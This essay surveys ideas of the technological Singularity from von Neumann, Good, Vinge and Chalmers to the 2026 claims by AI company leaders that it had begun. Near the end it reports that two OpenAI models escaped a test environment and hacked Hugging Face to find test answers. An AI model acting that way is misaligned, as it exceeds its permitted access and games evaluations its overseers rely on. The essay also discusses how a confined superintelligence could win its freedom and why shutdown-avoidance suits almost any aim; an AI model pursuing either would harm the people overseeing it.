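AI systems had become much better at long tasks by 2026. METR measures this by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By May 2026 its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than that. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

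The ARC Prize Foundation tests how well AI systems learn something new. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions and that people can solve. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

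The higher score set off a dispute over whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI said the model had saturated the benchmark, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the idea. The gap between the two scores is a reason for caution, since a system that could do anything a person can should not need special software to remember what happened earlier in a game. Even the lower score, though, was more than a hundred times the best result from six months earlier.

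Kurzweil had not said that his forecast had come true either. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises an interview in which he said that many things would resemble AGI but that people "really won't be convinced in 2026". He still expected people to generally agree by 2029 that AGI had arrived.

### Strong AI before nanotechnology

AI has overtaken nanotechnology, which Kurzweil had expected to come first, so the revolutions have not followed the order of the letters GNR. This has not held back strong AI, which did not need the help he thought nanotechnology might give. Ordinary chips provided enough computing power, and AI systems learned from text. Nanotechnology now depends more on AI, which would have to solve problems that have held the field back since the 1980s. AI has begun to help with the earliest of these, designing new proteins, which was the first step in Drexler's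 1981 plan. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, and biochemists use similar programs to design new ones.

The change of order also affects what Kurzweil means by merging with AI. In 2005 he expected nanobots to be adding to people's intelligence in the 2020s, before or soon after machines reached human level. The rules of his wager with Kapor exclude judges and contestants whose intelligence has been raised by neural implants or genetic enhancements, in case such people were common by 2029. On his current dates, people would live for some years alongside machines as capable as themselves without being able to merge with them. If nanobots came only in the late 2040s, this period would last nearly two decades, while the machines kept improving.

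## The Singularity before Kurzweil: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the future of technology dates from 1958, when Kurzweil was ten. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, a mathematician who helped to invent the modern computer and had died the year before. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

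Ulam wrote nothing more about it. He did not mention intelligent machines, suggest a date or make clear which of the two men had used the word. His wording may not be exact. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste", although he had time to revise it.

Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function neither settles towards a finite value nor simply grows to infinity. For complex numbers z, the function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. However close z stays to that point, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often. If they meant the term literally, they were picturing a future in which almost anything could happen, rather than a curve that shoots upwards. The phrase may equally have been a casual figure of speech between mathematicians.

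Von Neumann raised a different concern in *Can We Survive Technology?*, his 1955 essay for Fortune, where he argued that technology had outgrown the Earth. Industrial growth had been fairly safe while countries had room to expand, but that room had run out. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", without superhuman minds. Singularity Weblog's later *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* attributes the image of "a looming event horizon" to von Neumann, but Ulam does not use it.

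### Earlier candidates

The political scientist Mahendra Prasad traces the idea back much further. He argued in 2019 that the French philosopher Condorcet had described an intelligence explosion by 1794. Condorcet expected better education, better methods and perhaps better inherited abilities to strengthen one another without any foreseeable limit. Prasad has a case, because this is a feedback loop, but it improves people over generations and involves no machine that designs its successor. Vinge does not list Condorcet among his sources.

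The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines were evolving and would eventually displace people. In his account people improve the machines, so he did not describe an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. His influence can be traced to Turing, who mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he said that machines would probably take control.

The American historian Henry Adams proposed in 1909 that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. By his calculation, a mechanical phase of 300 years would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and then a final phase of about four, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. The result depends on the unit he chose. In months, the mechanical phase is 3,600 long, and the square root of that is 60, so the electrical phase would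 last five years instead of 17. Like Kurzweil, Adams extended a curve through history to a date, but he had no theory of machines that improve themselves.

The closest ancestor of the idea is John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which machines under attack by aliens design better machines, which go on to improve on themselves. Campbell gave no argument that this would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers names the story as a forerunner in *The Singularity* (2010).

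### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Turing had already come close to it in 1951, when he warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would "feel greatly humbled" even if they could keep control by turning off the power (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good added that such a machine could build a better one. By 1959 he had described the resulting "explosion", and he left open whether it would end in utopia or extermination.

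Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how machines might begin to design better machines. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one that matched the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance "far faster than has ever occurred before".

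The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever."
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
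4. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* calls Good's argument a "simple and elegant proof". It is elegant, but it proves less than Good claimed. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better at design than they are. It can then design a better machine than people could, and so one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so each machine is better than the last. But the improvements might shrink, so the machines need not become much better.

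Good's argument needs a further premise, that each improvement does not make the next one much harder. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence nearly 14,000 times. Chalmers suggests another possibility, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations followed.

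Good knew the process might stop. In 1962 he considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, which would leave machines useful for searching records, translating and writing uninspired poetry. He thought the odds were against a ceiling but gave no real evidence. As evidence for the premise, Chalmers points out that a modest gap in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. The comparison makes the premise look stronger than it is, because Turing drew on the work of earlier logicians and needed teams of engineers to build his machines.

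The evidence from chipmaking points the other way. Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more researchers than the one before. But people did all that research, and Good's argument concerns what would happen if the researchers improved too. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, frames this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky called it an open problem, and nobody had measured the returns over many generations by late 2026.

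The second step also assumes that a machine that can design a better machine can quickly produce one. Design is an intellectual activity, but building and testing a machine takes materials, factories and time. A brilliant designer who has to wait two years for each new chip cannot improve machines fast enough to cause an explosion.

Many people who quote Good leave out his proviso that the machine be docile. Chalmers and the quotation site organism.earth both end the quotation just before it. The blog post *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reprints the whole passage. The proviso matters because it is circular. People could rely on the machine's advice about control only if it was already docile, so they would have to solve at least part of the problem before they switched it on.

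Good became more pessimistic about ultraintelligent machines. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers wanted to show exactly what an opponent of the explosion has to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

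1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Kurzweil does. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to try.

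For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to simulate. The second premise depends on whether AI is made by an "extendible" method, meaning one that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning method or train the program for longer. Chalmers argues that biological reproduction is not, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent.

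The third premise is Good's argument, and here Chalmers states the hidden assumption openly. He calls it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then sorts the ways the explosion could fail:

| Obstacle | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, people cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains shrink |
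| Correlation | Machines become much better at designing machines but not at the things people care about |
| Manifestation | Machines or people could continue the process, but a disaster, a shortage or a choice stops them |

Chalmers considers shrinking gains perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks motive is the most likely reason for failure. People might prevent the research, or an AI+ might decline to create its successor. Good worried in 1962 that a "selfish" machine might not want to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A machine could still object that the improved version might no longer share its aims.

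An editor of the book in which Good's 1962 essay appeared had also raised a version of the correlation obstacle. He noted that even a very good AI might fail to solve some problems, and gave psychical research as his example. The example is weak, since the lack of progress there may mean that there is nothing to find, but the general point holds. A machine that writes excellent programs might be no better than people at making peace, and Chalmers accepts that nobody knows how closely such abilities are correlated.

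The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in an article for the transhumanist institute IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence, and nobody has a scale that covers mice, people and machines. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He suggests replacing "intelligence" with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. This makes the claim easier to test, but it then depends more heavily on the correlation between programming and other abilities.

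Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that no machine can keep up. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Muehlhauser (2012) replied that an intelligence explosion requires machines only to far outperform people, not to solve every problem efficiently. This answers the claim that complexity makes an explosion impossible, but the gains could still shrink if designing better minds is itself a problem that gets harder this quickly.

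### Solomonoff's infinity point

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine is cleverer than the one before it. According to a second argument, each machine is faster than the last, so the next one arrives sooner. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that either explosion could happen without the other.

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, worked out the speed argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from a time when artificial researchers as capable as people are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on new artificial researchers, then

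dc/dt = Rx.

He also assumed that the community improves computing at a rate proportional to its size:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

He chose the constant A so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The square of c makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity on a definite date. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, enough machines to equal a tenth of the community, the "infinity point" comes after about 11 years. Changing the amount spent moves the date surprisingly little. Ten times as much spending brings it forward to just under five years, and a tenth as much delays it to about 21.

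Most of the growth comes at the end. In the 11-year case, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, but only about one more to reach a hundred times its original size. By then the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. Better programs might reduce it that fast for a while, but no chipmaker could design a new process, build a factory and ship the chips in two weeks.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when infinities appear in science, they usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also identified the weak point, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past declines in cost had required a series of inventions, from the vacuum tube to the integrated circuit, and he could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past"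 that more would follow.

Solomonoff's loop could continue even as research became harder. Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply that each doubling in chipmaking took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling also halves the price of an artificial researcher, so the same money buys twice as many, far more than the extra 15 per cent needed. The model is much weaker where research depends on things that cheap computing does not provide, such as experiments, electricity and factories.

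### Yudkowsky's series

Yudkowsky reduced the speed argument to a few lines in 1996, when he was a teenager. Chalmers quotes them. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that machines as intelligent as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the one after that into six months. The total is

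2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, because each term is half the one before, so speed would double infinitely often within four years. Chalmers adds that if each new machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite by the same date.

The result holds only if each doubling takes the same amount of work and all of that work speeds up with the machines. The table shows what happens if either condition fails.

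| Assumption | Time for ten doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's original | 4 years | Infinite speed by the end of year 4 |
| Each doubling takes 50 per cent more work than the last | 7.5 years | Infinite speed by the end of year 8 |
| Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last | 20 years | One doubling every two years, for ever |
| The work stays the same, but building each machine takes six months | 9 years | One doubling about every six months |

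Increasing difficulty only delays the infinity, unless the difficulty at least doubles at each step. A fixed delay at each step, however short, prevents it, although growth can still be very fast. The laws of physics guarantee some delay. In Yudkowsky's series, the 60th doubling takes about a tenth of a billionth of a second, in which light travels three centimetres. A signal could not cross a machine of ordinary size in that time, let alone allow the machine to redesign itself.

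Chalmers accepts that physics would end the series. But he argues that speed and intelligence might still reach whatever limits physics sets, and that human brains are unlikely to be near those limits. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article "obsolete" and dropped the argument based on hardware trends.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge introduced the term "Singularity" in its modern sense. In a one-page column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He thought this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who could not set a believable story more than about a century ahead unless a war held technology back.

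He had run into this problem in the 1960s. After writing a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer had raised, he proposed a sequel about a person. Campbell, by then a magazine editor, turned it down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) shows the Singularity only through people who missed it. They have travelled into the far future inside bubbles where time stands still, and come out to find that everyone else vanished during the twenty-third century. The survivors argue about whether humanity died or became something greater, and even those who left last, with the most advanced technology, do not know.

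The 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, makes the case without fiction. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and saw four ways to get it:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
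- Biologists improve the natural human brain.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 76 per cent. But he wrote that the first three rely on better computer hardware, and in another version of the essay he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. Routes that depend on the same thing tend to fail together, so having four of them raises the chance of success by less than it would if they were independent.

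Vinge thought the second and third routes, which he called intelligence amplification, might be easier than building an artificial mind, because nature had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and these began a few years later. He had hoped amplification would also be safer but came to doubt it. It could create a superhuman elite that still had the aggressive instincts evolution gave people, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

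### The prediction horizon

Vinge's most original claim was that the Singularity limits what people can predict. He called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." People can predict one another because they can imagine being in each other's place, but they cannot do this with a mind much greater than their own.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which thinks in better ways and which speed alone would not produce. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. His horizon concerns the strong kind, because a fast human mind would still have thoughts we could recognise.

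The claim is partly right. A chess beginner cannot reliably predict the best program's next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Good had made a similar point in 1965. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design their successors and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The same beginner can predict with great confidence that the program will win. Yudkowsky later used chess to make this objection to Vinge. A greater mind's methods are harder to foresee, but its success is easier to predict if the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. If Vinge's horizon depended on intelligence alone, a stronger chess program would make the result of the game harder to predict, when in fact it makes the result easier to predict.

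People can't count on knowing a superhuman machine's aims, and without knowing them, they can't be sure what it will achieve or how. They could still predict some things. The machine would have to obey the laws of physics, and almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and with nobody able to switch the machine off. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection from an online debate, one contributor observes that other species cope with people by predicting the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about greater minds without understanding them.

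In the same essay, Vinge also made predictions about the world beyond the Singularity's horizon, which he offered as "our best guesses". He forecast that superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He expected this to weaken the idea of a separate self, and with it ordinary ideas of good and evil.

How far ahead someone can predict therefore depends on what they want to know. A novelist has to imagine characters, motives and a plot, and cannot do that very far ahead. A government that wants to know whether people will survive needs far less detail, and can make progress by asking what aims the machines are likely to have.

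### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge believed that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen even if every government understood and feared the threat. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." When Chalmers discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block such research, because if it did, a foreign power would probably succeed first.

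He also rejected two ways to make the machines safe. The first was Drexler's proposal to confine them and examine their results before anyone used them. Vinge compared this to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

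Vinge's argument about confinement is strong, though it assumes that the masters keep asking for advice and acting on it. His argument about competition conflicts with it. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the country that builds one first gains nothing, so governments that accepted both arguments would have no reason to race. They would race only if some of them believed in the advantage but not the danger, or thought that a rival did. It is plausible that governments behave this way, but prevention then becomes a problem of persuasion and trust, which is difficult but not impossible to solve.

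### A future without a Singularity

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. In 1993 he noted that some researchers thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the time could be ten billion times too weak. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and performance would begin to level off early in the twenty-first century. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up". He expected people to remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

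He returned to the subject in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?". He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome unless a catastrophe came first, but he wanted to plan for the alternative. This time he gave software as the reason it might not happen. In what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", large programs become too complicated to finish, and demand for faster hardware dries up because nobody can make good use of it.

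He described three futures that could follow. In one, the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War returns and ends in a war that destroys civilisation. In another, a long peace holds while the population slowly falls and people live well. In the third, civilisation collapses and recovers many times over thousands of years. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space so that a disaster on Earth would not end humanity.

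These scenarios are useful because Vinge named signs that would show the Singularity was not coming. Neither had appeared by late 2026. The price-performance of computing was growing more slowly than Kurzweil had forecast but had not levelled off, and writing software had become one of the things AI did best. The nuclear scenario is different because a war could end progress however well the software worked.

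## Three meanings of the Singularity, and whether it began in 2026

In 2026 several technology company leaders declared that the Singularity had begun. Whether they were right depends on which meaning they used, because Kurzweil, Vinge and Good had described different things. Yudkowsky separated the three ideas in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, and gave each a modest "core" claim and a strong one.

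| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when a technology will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
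| Intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits |

The explosion in the strong claim would work like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. If each triggers 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

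Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that the same curve will hold after machines surpass people. If Vinge's strong claim is true, nobody can know whether it will. If Yudkowsky's is true, progress will be much faster than the curve predicts, because the designers will think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

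The conflict affects Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity much more than his 2029 date for strong AI. The 2029 forecast concerns a world in which people still do most of the inventing. But he reached 2045 by extending a curve for another sixteen years, through the period when Vinge would expect forecasts to fail and Yudkowsky would expect the curve to break.

Kurzweil has an answer to each. In 2005 he pointed out that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and he thought people could reason about the Singularity the same way. He mostly forecasts how much computation will exist, which is easier than forecasting what superhuman minds will do with it. As for the explosion, he could say his curve already includes the feedback, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. He also expects the first strong AI to be no better than an ordinary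 person at improving itself.

These answers are reasonable for the early 2030s but less convincing for the 2040s, because the historical curve covers only a period when human designers set the pace. It gives no information about how fast progress would be without them.

### Sandberg's survey and Hanson's jumps in growth

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Besides Yudkowsky's three, they include a shift to a new kind of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Another is infinite progress, which Sandberg found almost nobody willing to defend. Yudkowsky had already objected to defining the Singularity as the start of a slowdown, because that definition includes no argument about what would follow from it.

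Sandberg also showed how small a change in assumptions separates Kurzweil's kind of growth from an explosion. Let X be the amount of knowledge, starting at 1. Two of the models he reviewed differ only in whether the logarithm is squared:

| | Double exponential | Explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dX/dt = (1 + ln X) × X | dX/dt = (1 + (ln X)²) × X |
| Solution | X = e^(e^t − 1) | X = e^(tan t) |
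| X at t = 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| X at t = 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| Reaches infinity | Never | At t ≈ 1.57 |

At t = 1 the explosive curve is still the lower of the two, so someone with data only up to that point could easily choose the wrong formula.

Kurzweil defended the first kind of growth in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec. He argued that doubling the number of people on the internet does not double its value to each user. If the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users n, the total value grows as n log n, which is too slow to reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg found a weakness in a different part of Kurzweil's model, the assumption that spending on computing grows at its own steady rate. If new knowledge also made people richer and they spent some of that wealth on computers, the same equations would produce explosive growth.

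The economist Robin Hanson uses the word for a sudden, lasting jump in the growth rate of the economy. This version is the easiest to test, because governments measure economic output. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argues that at least two such jumps have already happened, one when people took up farming and another when they industrialized.

| Economy | Time to double | Increase in speed | Doublings |
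|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

According to Hanson, growth was fairly steady within each era, and he found little sign that it had accelerated in recent decades. Kurzweil, by contrast, argues that progress speeds up all the time.

Hanson calculated that another jump of the same size would make the world economy double every week to every month, but his figures of a 15-year doubling time and a 60- to 250-fold speedup give three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range matches the 6.3-year doubling time that Sandberg reports from Hanson's earlier statistical model. Either way, growth would be faster than any in the historical record.

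He thought only something affecting the whole economy could cause such a jump. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, which he estimated at less than a tenth of American output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would have a huge effect even if they never became more intelligent than people. Factories could make new workers much faster than parents can raise them.

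Hanson was unsure about the date. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he suggested that fast growth was about a century and a half away. Ten years later, he wrote that a transition was already overdue if each era lasts a similar number of doublings, but that a different comparison gave about 2075. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the magazine had made his opening too bold. He had written that the future economy "may follow" a great break with the past, but the published version said he expected one.

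### The declarations of 2026

In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports the following five claims, although the speakers did not all mean the same thing. Altman's words below come from his podcast appearance, and Clark's come from the text of his lecture.

| Speaker | Date | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January | "we have entered the singularity" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May | "in the foothills of the singularity" |
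| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 25 July | "We're now, like, in the singularity" |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August | "the world had entered the singularity" |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 17 October | "The singularity is here" |

Musk repeated his claim in a post on 22 July, again without a definition. Shivam says in *AI singularity explained* that Musk was endorsing Altman's view, but Musk posted three days before the podcast on which Altman spoke.

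Hassabis made the most cautious claim. His foothills metaphor implies that the Singularity is yet to come, and Shivam reports that he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He still expects the effects to be enormous, perhaps a hundred times those of the Industrial Revolution.

Altman seems to mean accelerating change. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he described AI as advancing exponentially, with no single tipping point. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) instead presents his remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself. He was more careful about that in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without help.

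The podcast's timing encouraged people to connect his claim with a recent accident. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Altman did not mention the incident on the podcast.

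For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) consulted an expert who did not accept the hack as proof of a Singularity. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”*, a Romanian news report, the expert called the models' behaviour "task-scoped autonomy", meaning that they pursued a goal people had given them rather than one they had set themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the hack as evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the models did something alarming to pass a test but did not design better models.

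The Collisons wrote to Stripe's investors that the world had entered the Singularity "as of January 1st", though they admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence came from the customers of Stripe, which processes online payments. Kahn reports that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the company's biggest increase ever, and that incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled. The median new customer of 2026 earned 50 per cent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

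Clark gave the fullest argument, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok. In the text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quotes Vinge's definition and says that "convincing evidence" had appeared that year. He mentions AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and systems that can operate laboratory equipment. He expects science as a whole to speed up, after half a century in which countries employed more and more researchers for smaller returns.

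Clark quotes Vinge but reasons more like Hanson. He told the audience that there was only one of him and that he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. He then asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of him at once. Sandberg had similarly concluded from growth models that the ability to copy skilled minds would probably make growth extremely rapid.

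All these speakers have money at stake. Altman's company was planning to sell shares to the public, and the Polish news report *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, from TVN24, says Anthropic was expected to do the same in November at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars. Investors will pay more for an AI company if they believe it is about to transform the world. Stripe also gains if investors think its customers are at the start of a historic boom.

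Those interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not make the claims false or fully explain who makes them. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI runs on, and in March he said AGI had effectively arrived. Yet Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* lists him among the sceptics because he dismissed talk of the Singularity as speculation.

Gary Marcus has gone further and compared Altman's promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos turned out to be a fraud. Marcus is attacking Altman's reliability, but the claim itself needs testing regardless of who makes it.

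### Accelerating change has no starting date

The declarations that the Singularity has begun are easiest to defend if the word means accelerating change, but then they contain very little information. No point on an exponential curve marks a beginning or a knee. Altman's remark that there was no tipping point is consistent with this, and it makes it hard to see why people are in the Singularity now if they were not in it ten years ago.

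A starting date would make sense if the growth rate itself had jumped. The Collisons offer this kind of evidence by comparing 2026 with earlier years at one company, Stripe. But Stripe's customers are unusual, since many are young software companies, which were the first to benefit from AI that writes code. Some of the new sign-ups may also have come from competitors.

Kahn cites broader evidence from the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found in US census data that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents that do work a founder would once have hired people for. This supports the Collisons' view that something changed, but the number of firms is a poor measure of economic output because a new one-person firm may earn very little.

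### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to make better AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which this could happen: AI could improve the software that runs on existing chips, the design of the chips, or the factories that produce them. It predicts that AI will automate the software loop first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. If software improvements alone could not sustain an explosion, combining them with better chip designs might.

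The evidence in 2026 mostly concerns software, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The company said its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May, according to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future. Clark says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But the amount of code is a weak measure of progress, because a long program can be useless and writing code is only part of research.

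Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. It also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI completes 26 per cent of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 74 per cent as long, so progress is only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time checking its work.

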